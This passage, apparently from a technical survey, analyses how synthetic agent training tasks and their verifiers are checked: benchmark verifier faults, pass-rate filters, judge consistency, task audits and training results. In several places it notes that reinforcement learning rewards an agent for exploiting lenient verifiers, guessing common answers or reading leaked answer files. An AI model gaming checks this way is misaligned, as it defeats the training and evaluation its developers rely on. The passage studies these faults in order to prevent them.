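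Zhang and colleagues use "near-miss" to mean a wrong result that is almost correct. For τ²-bench, they made near-misses by dropping one step of the reference solution or changing one argument to a neighboring value. On 33 tasks, the verifier rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught only 53% of the near-misses on these tasks. All 33 tasks would have met SynthAPI's conditions, provided the reference solution passed.

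They also made equivalents, which are results that differ from the reference but are still correct. A generator needs these to detect the fault in the fourth verifier in the table, which rejects every near-miss but also rejects a correct cancellation.

Altering a solution doesn't always make it wrong. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers cut or corrupted reference solutions and their outputs in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. A manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message. The other 10 were false acceptances, so a generator that treated every accepted alteration as a verifier fault would usually have been wrong.

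For a task with one correct outcome, a generator could avoid most of this by running each altered solution and using it as a negative case only if it changes the answer or the relevant data. This check is not enough for a task like DeepSeek's trip from Hangzhou, because a different itinerary may be just as good.

### Repeating the verdict

A verifier should also give the same verdict each time it checks the same result. Most programs do, unless they depend on the clock, a random number or an outside service. Zhang and colleagues ran the tests for 140 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified three times, and the verdicts changed on only two tasks.

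Model judges are less consistent. Wang and colleagues had three models judge 100 attempts five times each, using the evidence from code. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times for 90.8% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 82.0% and Qwen3.5 for 76.3%. The researchers consider GPT-5.1 highly reliable for reinforcement learning, but even occasional changes in verdict can harm training. If eight attempts are all correct, their advantages should all be 0. If the judge wrongly fails one, that attempt gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the others +0.38, so training discourages a correct attempt.

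Taking the majority of several verdicts would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. The judge cost about $1.80 per training step, for up to 1,024 attempts, so three verdicts on each attempt would cost about $5.40 per step.

### Veritas's five gates

Zhang and colleagues published *Veritas* in November 2026. Their main purpose was to generate verifiers for tasks that have none. To measure how good these were, they needed verdicts they could trust, so they first tested the official verifiers of existing benchmarks. A task had to pass up to five gates:

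1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the test results and rejects others.
3. If the researchers delete one of its checks, at least one test result exposes the deletion.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the test result or the verifier is at fault.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

How much the third gate shows about a verifier depends mostly on the test results it uses. For example, one verifier requires the 90-euro order to be cancelled and no other order to have changed. Without the second requirement, it would accept an agent that cancels both orders. If the test results include no such agent, the verifier could still score well with that requirement missing.

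The researchers applied all five gates to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth to two benchmarks of command-line tasks. On τ²-bench, 89 of the 146 tasks passed, and on SWE-bench Verified, 138 of the 140 did. Passing shows that a verifier can tell correct results from incorrect ones among those the researchers made. An agent under training will produce other results, and training rewards it for finding ones that the verifier wrongly accepts.

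### Faults in official verifiers

The same work exposed faults in verifiers that people already use to compare leading models. Zhang and colleagues confirmed each fault in this table by running an example:

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong result or reject a correct one |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a near-miss; on 24 more, an idle agent passes the database comparison |
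| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks to a reference patch with one block of changes removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | On 72 tasks, the verdict varies when the judge grades the same answer twice; on 47, the judge fails an accurate rewording of the reference |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 tasks accept a defective result |
| TB-Science | 70 | 3 tasks accept a defective result |

Agents' Last Exam has a separate grading program for each task. A language model read these programs and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The researchers ran examples for 70 of these and confirmed 36, in 27 tasks. Two were false alarms, one example failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks. The true number of faulty tasks is therefore probably higher than 27.

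One of these programs grades a task that assigns transactions to customers. It compares five totals but does not check the assignments, so it gives full marks to a result that lists every transaction under "unknown customer". Another checks a medical survival analysis by searching the code for five patterns, and it passes a solution that replaces the patients' survival times with random numbers.

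In MCP-Atlas, one model judge grades every task by checking the answer against a list of facts. It rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 tasks, and on 25 it rejected the reference facts copied word for word. The judge was supposed to allow a 5% error in numbers, but it failed numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed numbers that were 6% off on 40. A program would have made no mistakes in this comparison, which is a good reason to check numbers with code even when a model judges the rest.

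All six are benchmarks, not training sets, so these rates may not apply to generated tasks. Benchmark designers often write checks by hand and review them at length, which nobody could do for tens of thousands of training tasks. On the other hand, a generator can discard a task that fails a test.

It is probably more useful to know whether verifiers are too lenient or too strict than how often they err. Of the 158 suspected faults that survived review in Agents' Last Exam, 91 made the grading too lenient and 29 made it too strict. By contrast, machine-written verifiers tend to be too strict when written without a solution to test them on. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Replay catches many overly strict verifiers but no lenient ones, so near-misses are the most valuable test to add to a system that only replays its solution and checks the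 initial state.

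## Testing tasks with independent solvers and reviewers

A stored solution can pass a replay even when nobody could work it out from the question, for instance because the question omits Ana Ruiz's name. The obvious test is to give the task to an agent that has not seen the solution and compare its result with the reference answer.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the AI developer Reflection, calls running a task's reference solution "necessary but not sufficient". For command-line tasks, Reflection required the reference solution to get full marks in all five runs. It then had a strong model attempt each task, because an agent may run into a fault on a path that the reference solution doesn't take. A judge model also checked the successful attempts for signs of cheating or a missing tool.

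### How many successes to require

Four of the generators described earlier use this test with very different thresholds. *Agent-World* keeps a task if an agent succeeds in at least two of five attempts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* requires at least one success in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks. DIVE keeps tasks for reinforcement learning if one to five of eight attempts succeed. Dong and colleagues keep ToolSpace tasks if one or two of 16 attempts succeed, which left 653 tasks.

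A minimum number of successes screens out tasks that may be impossible, and a maximum screens out tasks that are too easy to teach the model anything. Both also remove good tasks by chance. Suppose a sound task has a probability p of being solved in each attempt, and the attempts are independent. With p = 0.2, it passes the two-in-five rule with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.26

so the rule discards about three-quarters of such tasks. With p = 0.01, a task passes the one-in-100 rule with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. The same calculation gives the other entries:

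| Chance of success per attempt | At least 2 of 5 | At least 1 of 100 | 1 to 5 of 8 | 1 or 2 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 63% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% | 34% | 52% |
| 20% | 26% | about 100% | 83% | 32% |
| 50% | 81% | about 100% | 85% | 0.2% |
| 90% | about 100% | about 100% | 4% | about 0% |

*Agent-World*'s rule therefore favors easy tasks, while DeepSeek's keeps most of the hard ones but needs up to 100 attempts per task. ToolSpace's rule selects tasks that its 35-billion-parameter model rarely solves. Some of these tasks will give no signal in training, where ToolSpace also uses groups of 16 attempts. If the model's true success rate on a task is one in 16, it will fail every attempt in 36% of such groups.

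### When a solver repeats the generator's mistake

Allowing more attempts keeps more hard tasks, but it also keeps more tasks with wrong reference answers, because a solver that makes the same mistake as the reference is counted as successful. Suppose the stored answer for Ruiz is 209.00, and the solver overlooks the returned order in 10% of its attempts. The other 90% count as failures, so the task looks like a sound task with p = 0.1. It passes the two-in-five rule only 8% of the time, but it passes the one-in-100 rule almost always. Even if the solver makes the mistake in only 2% of attempts, the task passes the one-in-100 rule 87% of the time.

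A maximum can make matters worse, because it removes sound tasks that the solver finds easy and keeps faulty ones that it "solves" now and then. Take 1,000 tasks, of which 50 have wrong reference answers that the solver reproduces 10% of the time. The share of wrong answers among the tasks that survive depends on how easy the sound tasks are:

| Rule | Sound tasks solved 20% of the time | Sound tasks solved 90% of the time |
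|---|---|---|
| At least 2 of 5 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| At least 1 of 100 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 to 5 of 8 | 3.5% | 44% |
| 1 or 2 of 16 | 8.9% | nearly 100% |

The right-hand column is an extreme case, since a real set contains sound tasks of every difficulty, but it shows why a difficulty filter should not also be used as the correctness filter. Such faulty tasks are especially harmful in reinforcement learning, because a single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about +3.87.

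A better check is to compare the answers from the failed attempts. If 14 of 16 attempts give 143.00 and only two give the reference answer of 209.00, the reference is probably wrong, although the pass count alone would suggest a hard task. Reflection used this idea for science questions, where a model reviewed the question, the reference and the graded attempts together. Agreement among several attempts on an answer that differs from the reference suggests that the reference is wrong. A rejected answer that makes sense under another reading suggests that the question is ambiguous, and different grades for equivalent answers suggest that the judge is unreliable.

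For web search questions, Reflection collected the answers that came up more than once and had a model compare them with the reference answer. It dropped a question if the model preferred the common alternative, if both answers satisfied the question, or if neither did. In the Ruiz example, this check would catch a second customer with the same name if some solvers found her and answered 82.50.

Reflection also compared a strong model with a weak one. A weak model is more likely to overlook the returned order, so if it does better than the strong one, the reference answer may wrongly be 209.00. For mathematics and science questions, Reflection dropped every question where the weak model did better. For search questions, it kept those where the strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or where the weak model never succeeded. Read literally,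 the second condition also keeps questions that neither model can answer, so Reflection has to rely on other filters to remove the impossible ones.

None of these comparisons catches a mistake that every solver shares with the generator, though using solvers from several developers should make such shared mistakes less likely.

### What zero successes mean

When every attempt at a task fails, the task may be hard, or its question, answer or tools may be faulty. *SearchArt* (2026), a system Huawei Cloud published in July, tries to tell these cases apart in stages. An agent first searches the web and builds a graph of facts and their sources. A language model then writes questions from parts of the graph, often replacing names, dates and places with indirect descriptions. The method therefore resembles execution-first generation and shares the risk of hiding the clue an agent needs to begin.

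After removing malformed questions, *SearchArt* has models make N attempts at each stage:

| Stage | Who attempts the task | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | A baseline model | Any success removes the task or lowers its priority |
| With tools | The same model | Any success suggests that a solution can be found; zero leaves the question open |
| With tools | A stronger agent | Zero successes removes the task |

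The last stage gives priority to tasks that the baseline model solved in at most half of its attempts. Using the same model in the first two stages is a good design, because a task that it solves only with tools probably depends on them. Testing with the stronger agent then gives hard tasks a second chance to pass. If N were 8, a sound task that the baseline solves 2% of the time would have an 85% chance of zero successes in the second stage. If the stronger agent solves it 20% of the time, the task has only a 17% chance of failing the last stage.

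Discarding the rest is sensible, and Reflection does the same for its terminal tasks, but it loses some sound tasks because many failures have nothing to do with the question. In Reflection's search tasks, some pages were missing from the search provider's index, and others were blocked by a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. An execution-first generator can have the same problem if it collects its evidence through one search service and the agent later uses another.

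A low yield is just as ambiguous. For DIVE's demonstrations, Chen and colleagues accepted 48,000 traces from a pool of 114,000 tasks, or 42%. The teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, which solved 41.2% of tasks in their separate test of three-round tasks. The close match suggests roughly one attempt per task. If so, and if wrong reference answers rarely pass,

yield ≈ v × s

where v is the share of tasks that are sound and s is the share of sound tasks that the teacher solves in one attempt. A yield of 42% could mean that every task is sound and the teacher solves 42% of them. It could equally mean that half are sound and the teacher solves 84% of those.

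Retrying the failed tasks would help distinguish these cases. In the first case, if all tasks are equally hard, a second attempt would solve 42% of the failures. In the second case, it would solve only about 12%, because most of the failures would be faulty tasks. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes the difference less clear, but a few more attempts by a stronger model would still be much more informative than the yield.

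DIVE's reinforcement learning filter kept 3,200 of 38,000 tasks, or 8.4%. This figure is even harder to interpret because the filter removes both tasks the model never solves and tasks it solves in six or more of eight attempts.

### Attempts without tools

*SearchArt*'s first stage catches answers a model can recall or guess. Reflection also dropped search questions a model could answer without searching. The Ruiz question should pass such a test, because her orders aren't in any model's training data.

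Guessable answers are harder to catch. Suppose the question is whether Ruiz returned any of her orders, and the correct answer is yes. A model that answers "no" whenever it lacks information will fail every time, so the question will appear to need the tools. Four attempts would nearly always expose the problem if models guessed at random, because the chance of four wrong guesses in a row is only 6%. In reinforcement learning, an agent could then discover that "yes" is usually right for such questions and stop looking up the orders.

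For mathematics and science, Reflection therefore also removed yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, questions whose wording left only a few possible answers, and questions with unusually common answers, such as 0, 1 or π. This was meant to keep a model from learning to guess instead of working out the answer. An execution-first generator could apply these rules before any solver attempts the tasks.

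If an agent fails a task without any tools, that does not show the task needs all of them. An agent could look up Ruiz's orders, remember a rate of 1.10 from its training text, and answer 143.00 without calling get_rate. Removing one tool at a time would expose this, but it takes a separate set of attempts for each tool.

For search tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* uses a separate filter that reverses its one-in-100 rule. Several agents with different settings propose answers, and a verification agent with a search tool checks these and the reference answer. The filter keeps the task only if the reference is correct and every proposed answer is demonstrably wrong. This removes easy questions and many that have a second valid answer. But because no proposed answer has confirmed the reference, its correctness depends on the verification agent's judgment alone. If that agent wrongly accepts a reference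 of 209.00, it will reject every solver that correctly answers 143.00, and the filter will keep the faulty task.

### An audit of generated web environments

Outside checks show how far a generator's own tests can be trusted. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (August 2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues generated 500 small websites with databases and tasks, then used programs and language models to find and repair faults. Their feasibility check searches for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that completes the task. Because the repair process also uses this check, a good score could mean only that the process had learned to satisfy it.

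They therefore sampled 720 tasks from 120 environments for each method and ran a second search program, with separately written code and a different search order. The authors also replayed 240 of the tasks by hand. They counted a task as wrongly marked feasible if the original check accepted it but both the second program and the replay found it infeasible. The last row below comes from the main experiment, in which people tried to complete the tasks:

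| | No checks | Simple rules | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check finds a solution | 48.6% | 53.2% | 94.8% |
| Second program finds a solution | 46.1% | 51.4% | 92.9% |
| Authors confirm by replay | 44.8% | 49.6% | 91.7% |
| Wrongly marked feasible | 12.4% | 10.7% | 2.3% |
| People complete the task | 36.9% | 27.2% | 91.4% |

The fall from 12.4% to 2.3% is good evidence that the repaired environments are better. But 2.3% of the 240 replayed tasks is only five or six, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 5%. Requiring both outside checks to agree also keeps the count low.

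The original check had far fewer infeasible tasks to miss after repair, so the fall does not show that it became better at spotting them. In the authors' replay, 55.2% of tasks were infeasible before repair and 8.3% afterward. The check missed 11–22% of infeasible tasks before repair and 26–28% afterward, depending on whether the error rates refer to all tasks or only to those marked feasible. This increase is expected because repair stops once a task passes the check, which leaves the faults that the check cannot detect.

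The column for simple rules suggests that a task can have a known solution and still be hard for people to complete. The rules raised the share of tasks with a known solution by almost five percentage points, but the share that people completed fell by almost ten. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the drop, but it may be because a program can try thousands of sequences that no person would think of.

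The researchers also audited the fault detectors, using 1,286 faults they had labelled by hand in 80 unrepaired environments. The simple rules found only 39.4% of the faults, but 96.1% of their reports were correct. The full system found 87.2% of the faults, and 91.5% of its reports were correct.

These websites are more like query-first tasks than execution-first ones, because a language model writes the pages, data and tasks before anything runs. An execution-first task starts from a sequence of calls that already works, so it should rarely be infeasible, and 12.4% is not a fair estimate of the infeasible share in such sets. Both kinds of task are subject to the gap between what a program can solve and what a person can find.

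### An audit of terminal tasks

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, August 2026), GPT-5.4 reviewed three pools of synthetic command-line tasks. It read each task's instruction, environment setup and verifier, without running anything, and chose one of eight verdicts. A task was "clean" if a correct solution would pass and the verifier really tested correctness. The other verdicts covered faults such as missing files, leaked answers and ambiguous instructions.

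| Pool | Clean | Verifier too weak |
|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% |
| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% |

One TMax task asks the agent to recover three events from a video, a program and a network recording, but a file in the agent's folder already lists all three. Another asks for a web server that listens on 127.0.0.1:8080. Its verifier searches the settings for a pattern that matches "listen 8080" but not the full address, so it rejects an agent that follows the instruction. An independent solver might expose the verifier's fault by failing the second task. It would easily pass the first, and someone would have to read the attempt to see that the answers came from the file.

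To test the judge, Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review 120 TMax tasks without seeing GPT-5.4's verdicts. They picked 15 tasks from each of the eight categories:

| GPT-5.4's verdict | Claude: clean | Claude: faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6 | 9 |
| Faulty | 11 | 94 |

The two models agreed on 100 of the 120 tasks, or 83.3%, about whether a task was clean. That sounds high, but a judge that called every task faulty would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 105. A common way to allow for this is the kappa statistic:

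κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here Pₑ is about 0.77, so κ is about 0.28, which is weak agreement. The models chose the same verdict out of eight for only 22.5% of tasks, though more than one verdict can be reasonable for a task with several faults.

Claude confirmed 94 of the 105 fault reports but only six of the 15 clean verdicts, so only the fault reports seem fairly reliable. Tasks judged clean are much more common in the whole pool than in this sample. Adjusting for that lowers the agreement to about 72% and suggests that Claude would call only about 21% of TMax clean. This estimate is rough because the sample has just 15 such tasks, but 35.8% is probably too high.

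Yao and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 attempt each clean task twice and dropped those it failed both times, which left about 3,500 of the original 14,399. Attempting a task tests whether its environment works, which reading the task cannot do. But the same model did both the review and the attempts, so a misreading in the review may well recur in the attempts.

The audit's relevance to execution-first tasks depends on how they are checked. DIVE compares a short answer with a reference, so its verifier cannot make the typical mistake of testing only whether a file exists. SynthAPI and FACET use generated verifiers that inspect a final state, and those verifiers could make that mistake. Both run a solution first, which would reveal the problem with the web server task if the solution used the full address, but would not reveal a weak verifier.

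### Reviewers who look for another answer

A reviewer who knows the intended answer may not notice that the question allows other answers. For software tasks, Reflection therefore hid the reference solution from the models that checked whether the instruction covered everything the tests required. The review had three criteria, with three model calls for each, and a single negative verdict rejected the task. If each call wrongly rejected 5% of sound tasks and the errors were independent, the nine calls would reject 37% of them. Calls to one model tend to share errors, so they probably reject fewer sound tasks than independent calls would, but also catch fewer flawed ones. Reflection could be this strict because it began with several million tasks, of which it kept nearly one million.

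Other reviewing agents tried to prove their objections by running code. One looked for ambiguous instructions and, where practical, wrote a different solution that fitted the instruction but failed the tests. In the shop example, it could take a question about "what Ruiz ended up paying for", write a program that includes the delivery fees, and show that the verifier rejects the program's answer of 154.00. Another agent looked for incomplete solutions that would pass the tests. A working counterexample is much better evidence of a flaw than a model's opinion, though failing to find one is only weak evidence that the task is sound.

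### What people can check

Human reviewers can reject a task that works but that nobody would ask for, such as DIVE's comparison of two stock codes. *SearchArt* has people remove questions with contrived conditions from its set written in the style of real users. A model then tests how much searching the remaining questions require.

Dong and colleagues used human review for the two benchmarks they built with ToolSpace, which have 398 tasks in total. Three experts with doctoral-level training independently reviewed every candidate task and its verification script, and a task needed approval from at least two of them. The experts' observed agreement was 93.1% (κ = 0.82), much higher than the agreement between the two models on TMax.

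These figures also give a rough indication of how many faults the automatic checks missed. If each expert simply approved or rejected each task, the figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.62, which means about a quarter of the verdicts went one way and three-quarters the other. Assuming most were approvals, the experts rejected about a quarter of the candidates, all of which had already passed a replay. Some of the objections may have concerned realism or difficulty, but there is little other evidence about the quality of execution-first tasks after replay. The ToolSpace training tasks come from the same kind of process without this review.

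The experts probably missed some faults too. They finished in two days, so if they worked eight hours a day, they had less than two and a half minutes per task. On the larger benchmark, models needed 56 to 61 tool calls per task on average, so the experts can't have worked through the solutions. Their agreement shows that they applied similar standards, but they could all have missed the same wrong total. The reviewers of *QUEST* sometimes spent over an hour on one example, so they could check much more.

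Nobody can spend an hour on each of 48,000 tasks, but people can review a random sample. If they check 200 tasks thoroughly and find no wrong answers, the true error rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 720 wrong answers in the full set. Reflection also had experts check its automatic judges, which makes better use of the experts' time when the same judge reviews every task.

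### Which test reveals which fault

Each of the five properties of a good task needs its own test:

| Property | Test that can reveal a failure | Example of a failure | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solution exists | Replay with only the agent's tools | The toolset lacks get_rate, so the replay stops | A solution with the answer written into it |
| An agent can find the solution | Repeated attempts from the question alone | The question hides Ruiz's name, and no attempt reaches C17 | The difference between a hard task and an impossible one |
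| The answer is unique | A search for other answers that fit, using different models | Solvers find 143.00 and 82.50 for two customers called Ana Ruiz | A second answer that no solver finds |
| The answer is correct | Recalculation from the stored outputs, and a comparison of the solvers' answers | The reference is 209.00, but most solvers answer 143.00 | A mistake that the generator and all solvers share |
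| The task needs the tools | Attempts without tools | A model knows which currency shops in Madrid use | An answer that a larger model knows or an agent learns to guess |

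## What training on these tasks achieves

Training on tasks from these generators raises agents' scores, often by a lot. It is far less clear how much of the rise comes from running the tools first, because each system also uses a strong teacher, a large amount of data and many new tools.

The main results are percentages, but the rows use different tests and are not comparable with one another:

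| System | Model trained | Before | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 30.0 | 36.0 | Average of nine benchmarks |
| ToolSpace | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 | Average of seven benchmarks |
| SynthAPI | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.4 | 77.0 | Not tried | AppWorld's harder test set |
| SyntheticAgentTraceQA | Qwen3.5-9B | 5.9 | 8.3 | Not tried | Numbers that match the reference, on its own tasks |

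For DIVE, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 48,000 demonstrations and then ran reinforcement learning on 3,200 tasks. The model gained an average of 22.2 points across nine benchmarks, but the gains varied widely. It gained an average of 26.8 points on the five benchmarks that use web search, browsing or code, which are also among DIVE's tools, and 16.5 on the four that require unfamiliar tools. Of those four, it gained 32 points on the one about finance, the subject of almost half of DIVE's tools. It averaged 11.3 on the other three, which cover hospital records, software repair and a mixture of office and web apps.

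*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports an experiment in which DeepSeek took a fine-tuned version of the model, turned extended reasoning off, and ran reinforcement learning on only its synthetic agent tasks. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench and on two benchmarks built on MCP servers, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. Reinforcement learning on only search and coding tasks, which produced DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, did not improve these scores.

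This is good evidence that the synthetic tasks teach something that search and coding tasks do not, but it isn't evidence that grounding helps, because the search and coding tasks were probably grounded too. DeepSeek says it had an agent write the search questions after exploring with real search tools, and ran each coding task's tests before accepting the task.

### What the teacher contributes

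Training on demonstrations accounts for 16.2 points of DIVE's 22.2-point gain, and reinforcement learning accounts for the other six. The demonstrations come from GPT-OSS-120B, which averages 43.7 on the same nine benchmarks, so the smaller model could learn a lot by imitating it. Demonstrations of other tasks by the same teacher might have produced much of the 16.2-point gain.

In ToolSpace, Kimi K3 was the teacher and demonstrated 34,376 tasks. The largest model trained this way rose from 44.6 to 56.6, overtaking K3's 49.7, and Dong and colleagues argue from this that the gains are more than imitation. The result rules out pure copying, but fine-tuning used only K3's successful attempts, and a student that sees only successes can become more reliable than its teacher. The largest model also started from GLM-5.2, which already beat K3 on two of the seven benchmarks.

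Reinforcement learning on 653 tasks added 2.2 points to the 35-billion-parameter model's average score. More than half of that gain came from τ³-Bench Banking, where the score rose from 34.0 to 42.3. Scores did not change on AutomationBench or on JobBench, a set of professional tasks.

What a student should imitate is a separate question. Ouajdi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 of SyntheticAgentTraceQA's examples. In one version, the models learned to reproduce only the tool calls and final answers, and in the other also the reasoning text in between. The scores are percentages on 200 held-out tasks from the same generator:

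| Models learn to reproduce | Gives an answer, 4B | Numbers matched, 4B | Gives an answer, 9B | Numbers matched, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 41.0 | 5.5 | 53.5 | 5.9 |
| Tool calls and answers | 59.5 | 9.8 | 86.0 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning text as well | 35.0 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 6.4 |

Training on the reasoning text clearly hurt. The 9B model still made 6.7 successful tool calls per task, but it seldom reached an answer within its eight turns. The better method's improvement in matched numbers is less certain, because standard errors are about 1.6 points and the 9B model's gain of 2.4 could be chance.

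The likely cause is that a language model wrote the reasoning after seeing the trace and the answer. In the Ana Ruiz task, for example, the reasoning might rule out the 60-euro order before the agent has listed any orders, when it could not yet know to do so. Ouajdi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but SynthAPI's results are consistent with it. SynthAPI's models also train on reasoning text, but the teacher writes it while attempting the task, and the models improve a great deal. Execution-first generators that write reasoning backward from a finished trace should therefore probably leave that reasoning out of the training data, or have a teacher solve the task afresh.

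### Variety against quantity

Chen and colleagues varied the tools and the number of demonstrations separately, with 300 training steps each time. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, the scores after fine-tuning were:

| Tools used to make the tasks | 12,000 demonstrations | 48,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Search and browsing only (2) | 20.0 | 21.5 |
| Finance (174) | 20.1 | 25.1 |
| All domains (373) | 28.1 | 30.1 |

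The paper emphasizes that 12,000 varied demonstrations beat 48,000 made with search and browsing alone. This comparison overstates the benefit of variety, because several benchmarks require tools that the search data never included. On the four general web-research benchmarks, the varied set tied on one and led by less than three points on the others. The finance results allow a fairer comparison. Starting from 12,000 finance demonstrations, adding the other domains raised the score by 8.0 points, while quadrupling the data raised it by 5.0.

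The training length also limits how much the larger sets could help. With a batch size of 64, 300 steps cover 19,200 demonstrations, so the runs with 48,000 used at most 40% of them, unless each batch entry packs several together. The table therefore shows the value of variety for a fixed amount of training. Longer training might have favored the larger sets.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning increases the benefit of variety. Reinforcement learning added 4.6 points with one domain, 3.5 with two, 4.4 with three and 5.6 with four. The number of reinforcement learning tasks grew along with the number of domains, so I would not read much into this trend.

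ToolSpace's results are consistent with this. The 35-billion-parameter model scored 25.2 on AutomationBench after training on one-sixteenth of the demonstrations, drawn from the whole dataset. When the training data came from only one-sixteenth of the environments, it scored 9.2, barely above the untrained model's 8.2. If the two sets were similar in size, which Dong and colleagues do not state, the difference comes almost entirely from the range of environments. Quantity also helped, as training on all of the demonstrations instead of half added 4.6 points.

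The largest study of this question is *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, in which researchers at Apple trained 849 models on different selections of SynthAPI's 458,752 tasks. They varied four quantities:

- A is the number of apps, each with its own database design and a median of 144 tools.
- T is the number of instructions per app.
- S is the number of starting databases per instruction. In the shop, each one could give Ruiz different orders.
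- D is the number of batches of data in each database. The first holds what the task needs, and the others hold distractors, such as other orders.

The best mix of apps and databases depended on the number of tasks. With 64 to 512 tasks, eight apps gave the best results, but from 4,096 tasks on, 64 apps did. One database per instruction was best up to about 512 tasks, two up to about 4,096, and four beyond that. The researchers suggest that a small set of tasks teaches more when it concentrates on a few apps. Running out of things to do in each app does not explain why larger sets benefit from more apps, since even with 1,024 instructions per app, the tasks used only about half of a typical app's tools.

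The researchers summarize the results in a formula:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

P is a score scaled so that 0 is the untrained model's result and 1 is the best result any trained model reached. The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted for each model size. The first factor is an upper limit that rises with variety, and the second shows how close the model gets to that limit as the number of instructions per app grows.

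Take two sets of 32,768 tasks. One has 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and two batches of data. The other has 64 apps, 128 instructions, four databases and four batches. With the 9B model's constants, the formula gives

0.762 × 0.985 = 0.751 and 0.892 × 0.935 = 0.834

so the second set should do better, although it has only a quarter as many different instructions.

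The formula's average error was 0.03 on the runs with the most computation, which the researchers had not used to fit it, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on the number of tasks. Half of the score comes from tasks that SynthAPI generated, so the formula partly predicts performance on tasks like those used in training. The formula also treats apps, databases and distractors as interchangeable, a simplification that is unlikely to hold far beyond the tested range.

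The better mixture helped less than training on more data. It raised scores by an average of 2.5 points across three outside benchmarks and three model sizes. Training on all 458,752 tasks, with four passes over the data, added another 7.3 points. This qualifies DIVE's result, since a varied set can still be much too small.

### Resemblance to the benchmarks

Chen and colleagues describe all nine benchmarks as outside DIVE's training distribution, but three of them (GAIA, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp) supplied example questions for the generator, which could have made the training tasks resemble those tests. This doesn't seem to explain the gains, because the model improved by an average of 21.8 points on those three benchmarks and 22.4 on the other six.

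For ToolSpace, Dong and colleagues removed training data that overlapped with the test sets. They ranked the environments by similarity to each benchmark and compared training on the most similar half with training on a random half. On four benchmarks the results differed by at most 1.7 points, and they conclude that the gains do not depend on similar environments. But a random half contains about half of the most similar environments, which may be enough to produce the gains. Training on the least similar half would be a stricter test. Their conclusion also leaves out τ³-Bench Banking, where the score rose from 19.6 with half of the environments to 34.0 with all of them. A few banking-like environments could have caused that increase.

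### Executed tools against imitated ones

If grounding matters for training, models trained with real tools should do better than models trained with simulated ones. Chen and colleagues compare DIVE with EnvScaler, which they class as query-first generation in simulated environments. Both systems started from the same untrained model, and EnvScaler's version gained 6.9 points, less than a third of DIVE's gain. Chen and colleagues think this supports running real tools first, but the two systems also differ in their tools, subjects and training data. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with hospital records, the two models nearly tied, at 56.6 and 57.3.

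The Apple researchers report results for two datasets in which a language model made up the tool outputs. These are success rates on AppWorld's harder test set:

| Training data | Tools | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 14.7 | 26.4 |
| Nemotron-Agentic | Imitated | 17.5 | 20.8 |
| SimSAT | Imitated | 58.8 | 65.4 |
| SynthAPI, all tasks | Executed | 66.4 | 77.0 |

SynthAPI did best, but SimSAT achieved 85% of SynthAPI's gain with the smaller model and 77% with the larger one, without running any tools. Both used GLM models as teachers, which makes this comparison closer than most, though the datasets and training still differed. Nemotron-Agentic, despite its 335,000 demonstrations, helped little or did harm, which the researchers attribute to its short and simple tasks. SimSAT and Nemotron-Agentic both imitated tools, yet the gap between them is far larger than the gap between SimSAT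 and SynthAPI. The length and difficulty of the tasks may therefore matter more on this benchmark than whether the tools ran.

### Experiments that change the checking

A few experiments come closer to isolating the effect of verification. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues repaired generated websites and then trained small agents in them with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They report that repairing the sites made the agents stronger and improved their transfer to three outside benchmarks, WebArena, WebShop and MiniWoB++.

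Infeasible tasks can waste time and also teach an agent to stop early, because this system rewards partial progress. If a shop has no checkout button, an agent can still earn credit for filling the cart, and may learn to stop there. Repair also nearly doubles the number of usable tasks, so some of the benefit could come from more practice. Training on the same number of feasible tasks, with and without infeasible ones mixed in, would separate the two effects.

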